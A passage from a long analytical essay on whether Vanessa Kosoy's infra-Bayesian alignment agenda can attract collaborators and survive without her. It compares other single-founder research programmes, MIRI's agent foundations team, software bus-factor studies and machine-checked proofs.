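A doctorate may also affect which parts of the theory get developed. The research papers that Kosoy announced on the forum between May 2024 and June 2025 were all about learning theory. None was about physicalism, which concerns agents that reason about which computations the universe is running. The university may not be the reason, because she was already working mainly on regret bounds in 2022, and the agenda needs them. But her future students would have careers to think about, and a regret bound is easier to publish than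 a theorem about physicalism. They might strengthen the foundations and leave the alignment protocol to Kosoy.

### Whether there are enough people to hire

Kosoy did not assume that money alone would be enough. The first three risks in her Manifund request were that CORAL would not find a suitable researcher, that it would hire someone with too little skill, and that the line of research would fail. The researcher would also have had to learn the theory during the one year of salary, so even a very good mathematician might have had only a few months left for new results.

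Much richer organisations also worry about recruitment. Of Resolution's $160 million, $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

If AI makes academic careers in mathematics less secure, more mathematicians may look for other work, but they would not necessarily want to work on alignment. They could go into finance or software, often for better pay and without having to learn a new theory first. Those who leave because AI has become good at mathematics may also wonder how long Kosoy will need people to prove theorems. If AI can do more of that work, CORAL could produce more without adding staff, and would mainly need people who can choose the right definitions and problems. Few newcomers can do that when they arrive, so Kosoy would still have to train them even if more people applied.

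## How other programmes with one founder gained or lost collaborators

Kosoy's agenda combines difficult mathematics, dense founding texts, uncertain funding and a founder with little time, so its history alone can't show which of these keeps the group small. Other programmes that began with one person have only some of these problems. If readable texts or a reliable salary were enough to attract collaborators, the programmes that had them should have grown.

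### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, who ran the $500 contest to explain infra-Bayesianism, has his own programme. He thinks very different minds, human or artificial, will come to use many of the same concepts, because the physical world makes some summaries far more useful than others. If he is right, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI and use them to specify its goals.

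The most developed part of the theory is about latents, which are variables that an agent never observes directly but uses to explain what it does observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once you know the latent, one observation gives you no further information about another. The second, redundancy, is that you can work out the latent from any one observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. You can measure it in any part of the container, and once you know it, the molecules in one part give you almost no further information about those in a distant part.

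Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's, because Bob's latent must capture everything the two observations have in common, including Alice's latent. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could have used either observation itself as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each of them.

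The result also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, heads or tails. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for the result of a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

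A newcomer needs some probability and information theory to follow this, but not functional analysis. Wentworth's earlier posts were also much less formal than those by Kosoy and Appel. He relied on intuition and examples and left many proofs as sketches. In one post he planned to ignore some subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later".

None had come by the time Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed Wentworth's programme in *Natural Abstractions*. Two of the programme's main theorems had been public for about a year and a half before the reviewers wrote the first full formal versions. They complained that Wentworth had run no major experiments, although he regarded his central claim as mostly empirical, and that he seldom connected his ideas to existing research. They also pointed out that a vague claim is harder to criticise than a precise one, because a critic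 has to refute every reading of it, while a single counterexample can refute a theorem.

Wentworth replied that he preferred to wait until he knew the right formal version. Kosoy and Appel's experience gives him some support, because they later replaced notation and definitions that readers of their 2020 posts had learned. The two programmes made opposite choices about how to write, and each ended up with two main researchers. Readable, informal posts did interest people entering the field, but those people did not become contributors as a result.

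Wentworth has also tried mentoring. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) listed him among the mentors for that summer's MATS programme. Leon Lang worked on the 2023 review as a MATS scholar the following winter, so the fellowship paid for someone to tidy up Wentworth's proofs. Wentworth later stopped mentoring there, which may partly explain why newcomers seem to discuss natural abstractions less than before.

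It is hard to count how many people work on the theory now. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* names four people and estimates the total effort at between 1 and 10 full-time researchers. One of the four, Sam Eisenstat, has his own theory of concepts, called condensation. The page also lists a paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on whether different neural networks converge on similar representations. They study a question close to Wentworth's but don't use his framework, so they are not really his collaborators.

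Other people do write about the ideas directly. LessWrong's *natural abstraction* list includes work by Thane Ruthenis from September 2025 and Pablo Villalobos's 2022 comparison of causal abstractions with infradistributions. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, written by someone still learning the theory, aims to fill gaps in Wentworth and Lorell's explanations. This distillation is useful, but it is still an early stage of onboarding.

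Lack of money is a weak explanation for this group's small size. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work on natural latents, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more money for Wentworth's research than for CORAL.

The current state of the research may be a bigger obstacle. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) called natural latents a major foothold but said his main focus had moved to finding the next one, which was "wide open, very exploratory". He wants to know, for example, how minds represent the information that natural latents identify, and why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines. A newcomer to questions like these must first work out what an answer would look like.

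One commenter on the update also doubted the approach. They thought Wentworth was generalising from too few examples, and that natural latents lumped together very different things, such as one particular rigid object and the category "tree". They also expected concepts like love and humour to depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI might not learn them. The commenter had not followed the work closely since mid-2024.

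### Finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant developed finite factored sets at MIRI to infer the order of events from statistics alone. Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes start with a list of variables already chosen. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) instead starts with a set of possible outcomes and considers every variable definable on it.

A factored set describes each outcome by a list of coordinates, much as a pair of numbers describes a square on a chessboard. The history of a variable is the smallest set of coordinates that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part, but not all, of the other's.

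Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a machine prints the result on a card but gets it wrong 10% of the time. Let X be the coin, Y the card, and Z whether they match. The machine is equally likely to make a mistake after heads or tails, so X and Z are independent. Y and Z are dependent, because a card that shows heads is right about 97% of the time (0.72/0.74), while one that shows tails is right only about 69% of the time (0.18/0.26).

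If these patterns are not coincidences, they reveal the order of events:

1. X and Z are independent, so their histories have no coordinate in common.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every coordinate in X's history is in Y's history or Z's.
3. None of them can be in Z's history, so they are all in Y's.
4. Y and Z are dependent, so they share a coordinate that X's history lacks. X therefore came before Y.

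Someone who knew only that X and Y were correlated could not tell which came first. The extra information comes from Z, which an ordinary list of variables might leave out.

The mathematics starts out elementary, since everything is finite, but soon becomes abstract. A set of four outcomes has 4 possible factorisations, a set of eight has 1,681 and a set of twelve has more than 13 million, so a newcomer can check only tiny examples by hand. In the AXRP episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), the host, Daniel Filan, warned that the interview assumed more knowledge than usual and advised listeners to read or watch an explanation first.

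The 2021 paper had one author. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), its successor, had six and rebuilt the theory in language closer to mainstream statistics. It proved that the histories of two variables don't overlap if and only if the variables are independent in every distribution where the coordinates are independent, and it proved a similar result for conditional independence. Garrabrant had found the first proof, but Matthias G. Mayer devised the new formalism and a more elegant proof. Magdalena Wache wrote most of the paper and worked out how the theory relates to causal graphs.

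The paper is also useful to researchers outside alignment. Pearl's graphs generally can't represent all the independences among several measurements, their average, and a later event that depends only on the average, because the measurements completely determine the average. Factored space models can, so someone who studies causality can use them without sharing any of Garrabrant's views about AI.

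Mayer and Wache did much more than explain Garrabrant's work. He was a co-author, so the paper doesn't show what they would do without him, but few alignment theories have a central theorem that someone other than the founder has re-proved in a new formalism.

Some of the same people have also worked in other programmes. Lang, who wrote up the proof for the 2024 paper, had formalised one of Wentworth's theorems the year before. Mayer is probably the Matthias Mayer whom Kosoy mentored through PIBBSS in 2025. So there are people who can turn a founder's ideas into cleaner mathematics, and fellowships can find them. But several founders want the same few people, and one who recruits a collaborator may be taking them from another.

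Readers still had to work out some ideas for themselves after publication. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* tries to explain in what sense factored space models are a theory of time, because Pearl's book contained the mathematics but did not spell out the link to time that Garrabrant saw in it.

### MIRI's withdrawal from agent foundations

Garrabrant and several other theorists lost their jobs in June 2024, when MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time.

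MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or becoming its fiscal sponsor, which would have meant handling the administration for an independent group with its own restricted funds. They rejected both ideas. The announcement praised the team's work as "stellar" and did not mention any transitional funding.

One of the theorists was Abram Demski, who had advertised for an infra-Bayesian explainer two years earlier. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. He had spent much of his research time that year on MIRI's decision, and then on applications. He opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters make monthly payments, but did not expect it to become his main income. At $50 a month, the highest level when some of the first supporters signed up, 100 people would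 have given him $60,000 a year before fees.

No organisation was ready to take in the former team. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, someone who was helping the researchers thought they would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agendas. A new organisation, AFFINE, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for several of them but received relatively little, and people were still applying separately.

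The split shows how much a salaried team can depend on its employer's beliefs about the future. In the same comments, a MIRI employee explained that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed. Everyone on the team lost their income at once because MIRI's leaders had changed their minds about how much time was left, not because they had found a mistake in the theorems. CORAL has several funders, so it is better protected if any one of them changes its mind.

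MIRI's secrecy may also have made it harder to gain collaborators, because outsiders can't offer to help with a problem if they don't know anyone is working on it. Demski said he felt somewhat burned out on highly secret work and thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed research down. He planned to write more in public and open some of his research calls to anyone.

### QACI

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, is a proposal for giving an AI a goal defined entirely in mathematics. A person receives a question, spends a fixed period thinking about it, and records an answer. The AI's goal refers to what that person would have answered if the question had been different, as calculated from a mathematical model of the world that contains both the question and the answer.

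For example, the original question could be a file of random data, and the AI could consider what would have happened if the file had instead contained a question about which of two plans was better. The person could spend the interval doing research or writing a further question for another imagined interval. The hard part is defining which physical pattern counts as the file, and what it means to replace that pattern while leaving everything else the same. The definitions draw on algorithmic information theory, and no computer could carry out the full calculation.

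Leake had taken part in Refine, an incubator run by Adam Shimi, who wrote one of the early explanations of infra-Bayesianism. Refine was meant to help people develop new research directions of their own. When a programme like that succeeds, it can leave the field with more founders who need collaborators. In 2023 Leake started Orthogonal, a non-profit, to work on QACI, and published a formal version of the goal with one co-author.

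QACI had its own organisation but apparently never gained a large group of researchers, and it is unclear whether anyone still works on it full-time. The proposal had no textbook and no experiments for newcomers to run. Many alignment researchers would also have doubted that an AI could usefully pursue a goal that nobody can compute. We can't tell which of these mattered most.

### Singular learning theory

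Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory in Japan to explain how models such as neural networks learn when many settings of their parameters give the same behaviour. Standard statistical theory assumes that this doesn't happen. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to measure how much of the parameter space around a good solution performs almost as well, and showed that this affects which solutions Bayesian learning gives more weight to.

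A model with one parameter w is enough to show the idea. Suppose one solution has an extra loss of w² when the parameter is off by w, and another has an extra loss of w⁴. The parameters within 0.0001 of the best loss cover a width of 0.02 around the first solution and 0.2 around the second. In general, this volume shrinks roughly like

ε^λ

as the allowed extra loss ε approaches 0. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and here it is 1/2 for the first solution and 1/4 for the second. With n data points and an average loss of L on them, a Bayesian learner prefers solutions that make

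nL + λ log n

small. With 10,000 data points, the difference in λ is worth about 2.3, so the learner will choose the flatter solution unless the other has an average loss at least 0.00023 lower.

Watanabe's proofs are hard because they rely on the resolution of singularities, a deep theorem about simplifying shapes that cross themselves or come to a point. But newcomers could learn from his 2009 textbook instead of piecing the theory together from forum posts. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, brought the theory to people working on alignment. His former student Liam Carroll published a series of introductions in 2023.

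The same year, Edmund Lau and colleagues developed a practical way to estimate the learning coefficient of a trained network. Newcomers could then use software to measure how the coefficient changes during training, even if they couldn't prove Watanabe's theorems. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and five co-authors, including Carroll and Murfet, used such measurements to divide the training of small language models into stages. Watanabe was not an author of either paper.

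Hoogland directs Timaeus, an organisation that studies singular learning theory and how AI systems develop during training. According to a MATS profile, he became interested in how systems develop while he was a scholar in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. Lang and Gergely Szucs, Kosoy's most successful scholar, were at MATS the same winter. So one intake helped three theoretical programmes, and Hoogland's mentor came from outside the theory he took up.

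Watanabe did not himself have to train the alignment researchers who took up singular learning theory, which is good evidence against the strongest form of the view that founders must train their successors. However, Murfet, who had a university post and students, did something similar to what Kosoy does. Newcomers to the theory may still have needed an expert to tell them which problems were worth their time.

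Wentworth thinks that the theory, "or something like it", is probably necessary for understanding how networks represent the world. A commenter on his 2025 update objected that the theory describes a learner that compares every possible solution, whereas real training moves step by step through nearby ones. Step-by-step training will almost never find a solution with 1,000 parts if they are useless until all of them are in place, but it may find the solution quickly if it can be learned in useful pieces of up to 50 parts. Researchers can test this by training networks on both kinds of problem, so even those who think the theory is wrong can do useful work.

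### Inter-universal Teichmüller theory

The pure mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University had a secure job and close colleagues but could not persuade most experts. In 2012 he posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he set out inter-universal Teichmüller theory and claimed to prove the abc conjecture.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes that divide any of the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. The sum c is rarely much larger than this product. More precisely, the conjecture is that for any exponent above 1, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases. Mochizuki's theory works with several copies of ordinary arithmetic, linked in ways that preserve only part of their structure. He claimed that the distortion between the copies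 has a limit, and that the conjecture follows from it.

Other mathematicians held workshops in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016 in a serious effort to understand the theory, and Ivan Fesenko, Yuichiro Hoshi and Go Yamashita wrote surveys of it. Newcomers therefore had several teachers besides the founder. But many experts left the workshops without understanding the central step.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Hoshi in Kyoto. They concluded that it had a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, where Mochizuki compares quantities measured in different copies of the real numbers. Such a comparison is meaningless without a rule for converting between the copies, just as we can't compare 5 metres with 12 of an unknown unit. Scholze and Stix argued that any consistent conversion left the inequality too weak to prove the conjecture.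 Mochizuki replied that they had wrongly treated some objects as identical when his theory has to keep them separate.

More training could not settle this dispute, because Scholze and Stix rejected the argument after Mochizuki explained it to them himself. Publication did not settle it either. The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal edited at Mochizuki's institute, and he was its editor-in-chief but took no part in handling them. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona later announced his own version of the proof, which both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected.

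In 2023 the entrepreneur Nobuo Kawakami offered $1 million for a paper showing an inherent flaw in Mochizuki's theory, but the two sides still disagree. In 2025 Mochizuki argued for formalising the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A complete formalisation would have to state exactly how the copies relate to one another at Corollary 3.12, which is the point in dispute.

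Infra-Bayesianism has had no such dispute. Outsiders such as Matolcsi have asked whether its theorems are useful rather than whether they are true. Formal proofs would reassure readers that the results are correct but would not show that Kosoy has chosen the right definitions.

### What grew, and what it had

The table compares the cases. The final column gives the most recent evidence about each, some of which is more than a year old.

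| Programme | Mathematics | Teaching | Who pays | Work by others | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Moderate: probability and information theory | Informal posts, an outside review, MATS mentoring that has since stopped | Grants | Several people write about it, few extend the theorems | Wentworth and Lorell were looking for a new foothold at the end of 2025 |
| Finite factored sets | Moderate, but abstract | Papers and an interview | MIRI until June 2024, then individual funding | Mayer and Wache rebuilt the theory, with Garrabrant as co-author | Six-author paper in December 2024; no employer for the team as a whole |
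| QACI | Hard to define and impossible to compute | Forum posts | Orthogonal | Very little | Unclear whether anyone works on it full-time |
| Singular learning theory | Very hard proofs, but usable measurements | Textbook, introductions, software | Universities and Timaeus | Many papers without Watanabe | An organisation and an active experimental programme |
| Inter-universal Teichmüller theory | Extremely hard | Workshops, long surveys, several teachers | Kyoto University and private donors | A small group of supporters | Dispute unresolved and formalisation proposed in 2025 |

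Singular learning theory has harder proofs than natural abstractions but gained more contributors, so difficult mathematics doesn't by itself prevent growth. This may be because people can contribute to singular learning theory before they understand all of it. Someone can measure a learning coefficient, find something surprising and ask a mathematician for help, whereas a newcomer to Kosoy's alignment protocol has to learn two other theories first.

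Experiments may explain why singular learning theory grew, since they distinguish it from the other programmes more clearly than any other possible cause. Newcomers can get a result within weeks, even if it is negative, and see whether the theory predicts anything. Natural abstractions could have had this advantage, since Wentworth's main claim is about what real minds learn, but his reviewers found no major tests. Infra-Bayesianism gained its first working agents only in 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will attract people.

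An existing academic field seems to help less on its own. Kosoy can draw on learning theory, Garrabrant on causal inference and Mochizuki on a well-developed branch of number theory. But singular learning theory also had a textbook, and students could earn degrees working on it. Kosoy's doctorate and conference papers may give her agenda some of the same benefits.

The effects of second teachers and steady jobs are harder to assess because a programme's growth also produces them. Timaeus can employ people partly because researchers were already interested in the theory, and Carroll could teach it because Murfet had taught him. Mochizuki had both advantages at Kyoto for years, yet his theory still has only a small group of supporters. But MIRI's salaries let several theorists develop their ideas together, and much of the work on factored space models probably depended on that.

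Six programmes, counting Kosoy's, are too few to show which feature causes growth. Suppose four possible explanations each match just one programme, chosen at random, and none has any effect on growth. The chance that at least one would look promising because it matches the programme that grew most is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. The sample also leaves out theories whose founders gave up before anyone else noticed them, and singular learning theory is a generous comparison because Watanabe did not create it for alignment.

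Singular learning theory had also had much longer to develop than infra-Bayesianism. About 14 years passed between Watanabe's textbook and the first practical estimates of the learning coefficient in large networks. Infra-Bayesianism will not reach that age until 2034, counting from the 2020 posts.

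## What would be lost if the founder stopped

If Kosoy stopped working on the learning-theoretic agenda, others could still read her published theorems, but not the results she has never written up. Those who carried on would also have to decide without her which problems to try next, and find funding. Different people could make up for each of these losses, so a single bus factor is too crude a measure for the whole agenda.

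### Who has produced the theory since 2023

The table counts papers and research posts on the agenda from January 2023 to November 2026. A research post has new mathematics or a new argument about the theory. Kosoy's 2023 status report also counts because it has new research directions. Introductions, general reviews, announcements and questions don't count. Co-written papers count once for each author.

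| Author | Papers | Research posts | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | 7 | 2 | October 2026 |
| Alex Appel | 1 | 1 | April 2025 |
| Vinayak Pathak | 1 | 0 | October 2026 |
| Gergely Szucs | 0 | 3 | February 2024 |
| David Matolcsi | 0 | 2 | April 2023 |
| Viktoria Malyasova | 0 | 1 | March 2023 |
| Lorxus | 0 | 1 | September 2023 |
| Hanna Gábor | 0 | 1 | May 2024 |
| Marcus Ogren | 0 | 1 | April 2025 |
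| Manish Aryal and 14 co-authors | 1 | 0 | May 2026 |

The posts come from the list on LessWrong, which stops at December 2025 and gives no names for co-written posts, so the table may miss someone. The table also leaves out a 2024 paper on string machines, because the bibliography that lists it under Kosoy's name does not give co-authors.

Kosoy wrote or co-wrote seven of the eight papers, five of them alone. The solo papers are *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), *Ambiguous Online Learning*, and *Stringological sequence prediction I*, *II* and *III*, a 2026 series on predicting sequences of symbols. She wrote *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) with Appel and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) with Vinayak Pathak.

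Pathak gives CORAL as his affiliation, so if Appel is still there, the group has three known members rather than two. In July 2026 Kosoy thanked Pathak for reviewing a draft, and by October Pathak was a co-author. CORAL had won new grants by then, which gives some support to the view that a lack of money had been holding the group back.

Fewer people now contribute through the forum. Six people wrote its nine research posts in 2023, but there were only two such posts in 2024 and one in 2025. Meanwhile, the number of papers rose from none in 2023 to one in 2024, two in 2025 and five in 2026, and Kosoy was an author of four of those five.

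Software researchers use records like these to estimate a project's bus factor, also called its truck factor. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) first identify each file's main authors. Their program then removes the developer with the most files, then the next, until fewer than half the files have a main author remaining. The number of developers removed is the bus factor.

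We can do the same calculation with papers instead of files. Without Kosoy, the remaining authors account for three of the eight papers, so the bus factor is 1. Adding the research posts gives 20 pieces of work, but most of the people who wrote posts seem to have stopped. If we count only Kosoy, Appel, Pathak and the team around Aryal as still active, they account for 11 of the 20 pieces with Kosoy and 4 without her, so the bus factor is again 1.

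This method is only a rough guide, even for software. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers about the results, 84% of the valid answers at least partly agreed with the list of main authors, but only 53% with the bus factor. A published theorem also needs much less upkeep than a program. The next table therefore takes each part of Kosoy's work separately and gives a judgement of how many people would have to leave before nobody could do it.

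| What the agenda could lose | Who else could supply it | Bus factor |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the published theorems on learning | Appel, Pathak, Gelb and learning theorists elsewhere | 5 or more |
| Use of the published theorems on physicalism | Perhaps Appel and Ogren; Szucs has left | 1 to 3 |
| Unpublished results | Co-authors, for joint work | 1 or 2 |
| The sense of which problems matter | Perhaps Appel | 1 or 2 |
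| The ability to raise money | Nobody has shown it yet | 1 |

### An unpublished theorem

In an online exchange about the 2020 series, a reader asked whether anything forces an agent to consider the worst case. Other rules, such as considering the best case, seemed to give the same answers to Newcomb's problem. Kosoy replied that considering the worst case lets an agent have guarantees. She added that, according to an unpublished theorem, virtually any guarantee someone might want can take an infra-Bayesian form.

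The theorem concerns a ladder of requirements. A policy π meets requirement n if its expected payoff in every environment μ is high enough:

V(π, μ) ≥ fₙ(μ) for every μ

The thresholds fₙ rise with n, so each requirement is harder to meet than the one before. The aim is to find the policy that gets furthest through the sequence of requirements. The theorem is that, under mild assumptions about the thresholds, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which the maximin rule picks that policy.

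A case with two environments shows why this is plausible. Suppose that requirement n demands a payoff of at least n/10 in environment A and n/20 in environment B. One policy earns 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, so it meets requirement 8 in A but only requirement 4 in B. Another earns 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B and meets requirement 6 in both. The second policy gets higher on the ladder. We can reach the same verdict by doubling every payoff in B and taking the worst case:

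min(0.8, 2 × 0.2) = 0.4 and min(0.6, 2 × 0.3) = 0.6

The pairs (m, b) in an infradistribution can double a payoff because the weights in m may add up to 2, which an ordinary credal set can't do because its probabilities must add up to 1. The theorem would therefore justify both the maximin rule and the unusual objects that newcomers find hard to learn.

The theorem doesn't seem to have appeared since. None of the later papers and posts has a title that suggests it, though one of the longer posts could contain a version. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak defended the maximin rule by citing axioms that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989. That defense would have been a natural place to mention a theorem of their own.

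If Kosoy stopped, other mathematicians would have the statement of this theorem but not its proof or exact assumptions. Someone who knows the theory could probably reconstruct them, because a result is much easier to prove after an expert has said it is true. Losing the results she has never mentioned to anyone would be worse, and outsiders can't tell how many of those there are.

Kosoy's notes may preserve many of her unpublished results. In her disclosure about the third sequence paper, she describes detailed research notes that contain the algorithms and high-level proof sketches, but not all the details of the proofs. If her other notes are as good, a colleague could use them to finish much of the work. Sharing them with Appel and Pathak would take almost no effort, and all three people would then have to stop before the unpublished results were lost.

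### Choosing problems and raising money

Kosoy has published some of her judgement about which problems matter. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* ends with several open questions, including how to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds on regret, when a low-regret algorithm can run efficiently, and how to extend the theory from bandits to reinforcement learning. Her 2025 paper with Appel covers a simple kind of reinforcement learning, and her 2026 paper with Pathak addresses efficiency. So anyone who read that list in 2024 could have chosen a problem that led to a paper.

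But Kosoy was an author of both papers, so they don't show that the list is enough for someone working without her. The list also does little to show which question matters most for alignment.

Choosing definitions is harder still. In her series on sequences, Kosoy wants a predictor that runs efficiently, comes with a proven limit on its mistakes and eventually makes almost no mistakes on a rich class of patterns. She has tried several definitions of a simple sequence. Under one of the most general, the predictor makes few mistakes, but she could not limit how much memory it needs. She then chose a narrower definition that let her limit the memory. A successor can see from the papers what each definition achieves, but not how many others she discarded before writing anything down, or why.

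Appel is the person most likely to have learned this from her. He worked on the foundations from the start, and LessWrong lists him as the only author of a 2023 post on robust optimisation. But one post is weak evidence, and the papers counted here include none by him since 2025. A list of failed definitions, with a sentence on what went wrong with each, would help Pathak, or any later recruit, more than another list of open problems.

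Funding depends on Kosoy more than any other part of the agenda does. The appeal for a third researcher went out under her name, and two of the five earlier funders had paid her personally. There is no public sign that Appel or Pathak has raised money for the agenda. CORAL has grants for now, but funders who chose the project because they trusted Kosoy might not let someone else take them over. Appel's work at a leading conference would help him apply for grants, but he would still need referees who could vouch for his choice of problems as well as his proofs.

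### What happens to software projects and scientific fields

Many projects depend on one person, and some continue after that person leaves. In 1994 a participant on the Python mailing list reported that potential users were worried about the programming language's dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum. Python later attracted a large community of developers.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of these, 57% depended on one developer and another 25% on two. In 315 projects (16%), all the developers the project depended on had left at some point, meaning they had made no changes for at least a year. Of those 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived because new developers took over. A single newcomer was enough in 86% of the projects that survived.

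Less popular projects do worse. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with 36,464 projects, each with at least 10 contributors and 20 users who had marked it as a favourite. About 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new one. Projects that were older or had more contributors were more likely to survive. The first study also excluded projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained, which probably raised its survival rate.

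One newcomer is usually enough to keep a project going, which is the most encouraging result for the LTA. But the 2019 study also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over a project, and their main reason was that they used the software themselves. Work on infra-Bayesianism could stop without breaking any software people use, so that motive would be missing. A programmer can also run the code to see whether a change has broken it, whereas someone who changes a definition has to recheck the proofs. For both reasons, a survival rate of 27% to 41% is probably too optimistic for the LTA.

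A correct proof stays correct, unlike a program, which can stop working when the systems around it change. Someone could therefore revive infra-Bayesianism after nobody had worked on it for ten years, but that may be far too late for a theory meant to help align AI.

Research on the deaths of leading scientists is more mixed. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that after 112 eminent life scientists died early and unexpectedly, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

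A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked at the scientists' whole fields. After a scientist died, their collaborators published fewer articles in the field, but other researchers published more. The working-paper version, which covers 452 scientists, puts the average increase at 8.6%. The newcomers' articles drew on different earlier research and were more likely than usual to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leader while that person was alive.

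The fall among co-authors probably understates what would happen to the LTA. A life scientist usually has other collaborators and a laboratory that can continue, while Appel and Pathak would lose the person who built most of the theory they work on. The rise among outsiders is unlikely to make up for that loss. Outsiders wrote one of the eight papers since 2023, so an increase of 8.6% would add less than a tenth of a paper over a period of the same length.

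Kosoy also doesn't dominate her field as the star scientists did. For years she has invited people in with jobs, prizes and lists of problems. Most outsiders stay away because the theory takes so long to learn, and her leaving would not shorten that time. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers all limit which fields newcomers enter.

The agenda could still plausibly gain something from Kosoy's absence. A founder's early choices can last longer than they should because everyone else starts from them. More than three years passed between Kosoy's first post on physicalism and a published version without the monotonicity principle, even though she considered the objections to that principle serious. New people with no attachment to the original version might have dropped the principle sooner. But the mathematics of the new version came from Kosoy, so in this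 case she solved the problem herself.

The outsiders most likely to take over parts of the theory are economists who study decisions under Knightian uncertainty and computer scientists who work on reinforcement learning that is robust to model errors. They already have the necessary tools and could develop credal sets and regret bounds for their own purposes. But they would have little reason to work on physicalism or the alignment protocol, so infra-Bayesianism could continue to develop after the agenda it belongs to had ended.

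### Papers and second teachers

Journal and conference papers protect theorems best, because referees check the proofs and libraries keep the papers. Kosoy's seven papers since 2023 all concern learning, prediction or decisions. Physicalism still exists mainly as forum posts, although the alignment protocol depends on it and fewer people understand it than those topics. A full paper on physicalism would protect the agenda more than another paper on bandits, even if it were harder to publish.

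Someone has to keep the papers consistent with one another. Kosoy wrote about "imprecise bandits" in 2024 but called them "robust bandits" in her 2025 paper with Appel, and a newcomer has to find out that they are the same thing. A maintained textbook would solve this, but the one Appel planned apparently never got past its first exercise sheet. Gelb's series is the nearest substitute, and someone would have to be paid to keep it up to date.

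There is now good evidence that someone other than Kosoy can guide newcomers to a new result. The 2026 paper by Aryal and colleagues, which describes the first working infra-Bayesian agents, came from a group in SPAR, a mentoring programme for research on AI safety. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago was the mentor, and the other 14 authors contributed equally. None of them lists CORAL as an affiliation. The paper cites two of Gelb's introductions as well as the 2020 posts. Its code is public, and a workshop at a 2026 reinforcement learning conference accepted it.

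This result fits Demski's view about the value of clear writing, although Rapoport's guidance may have mattered just as much. It also shows that a small project can get support without Kosoy, since SPAR and the organisation Kairos provided all the funding and logistics. However, the group turned existing definitions into a program for small problems and did not have to decide how to develop the theory further. There is no evidence yet that any of the 14 will continue.

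Other people are writing introductions too. Kosoy and Pathak refer readers to a very short one on imprecise beliefs that David Dalrymple published in July 2026. So people can now learn the basics of the theory without being taught by Kosoy or Appel. Physicalism has no comparable second teacher now that Szucs has left.

### Machine-checked proofs

Kosoy's group could also translate its proofs into Lean, the language that Mochizuki wants to use for his theory. Doing this by hand takes a lot of work, and Appel and Kosoy's 2025 conference paper alone is 83 pages long. AI systems have already written out proofs from Kosoy's notes, so they might be able to do much of the translation. Someone who knows the theory would still have to check that the formal definitions mean the same as the originals.

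Errors would probably turn up in the proofs from 2020 and 2021, since few people have worked through them. AI systems have already found minor technical errors in Kosoy's notes for her third sequence paper. If she stopped, a successor who found a gap in an old proof could no longer ask her what she had meant, so it would be better to find such gaps now.

A checked version would also make the theory easier to change. Suppose a newcomer wants to weaken a condition in the definition of an infradistribution. At present they have to read every later proof to see whether it used that condition. If the proofs were in Lean, they could edit the definition and Lean would mark each proof that no longer worked. This would help a theorist in much the same way that tests help a programmer take over someone else's code. It would be especially useful for infra-Bayesianism because its foundations have changed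 several times.

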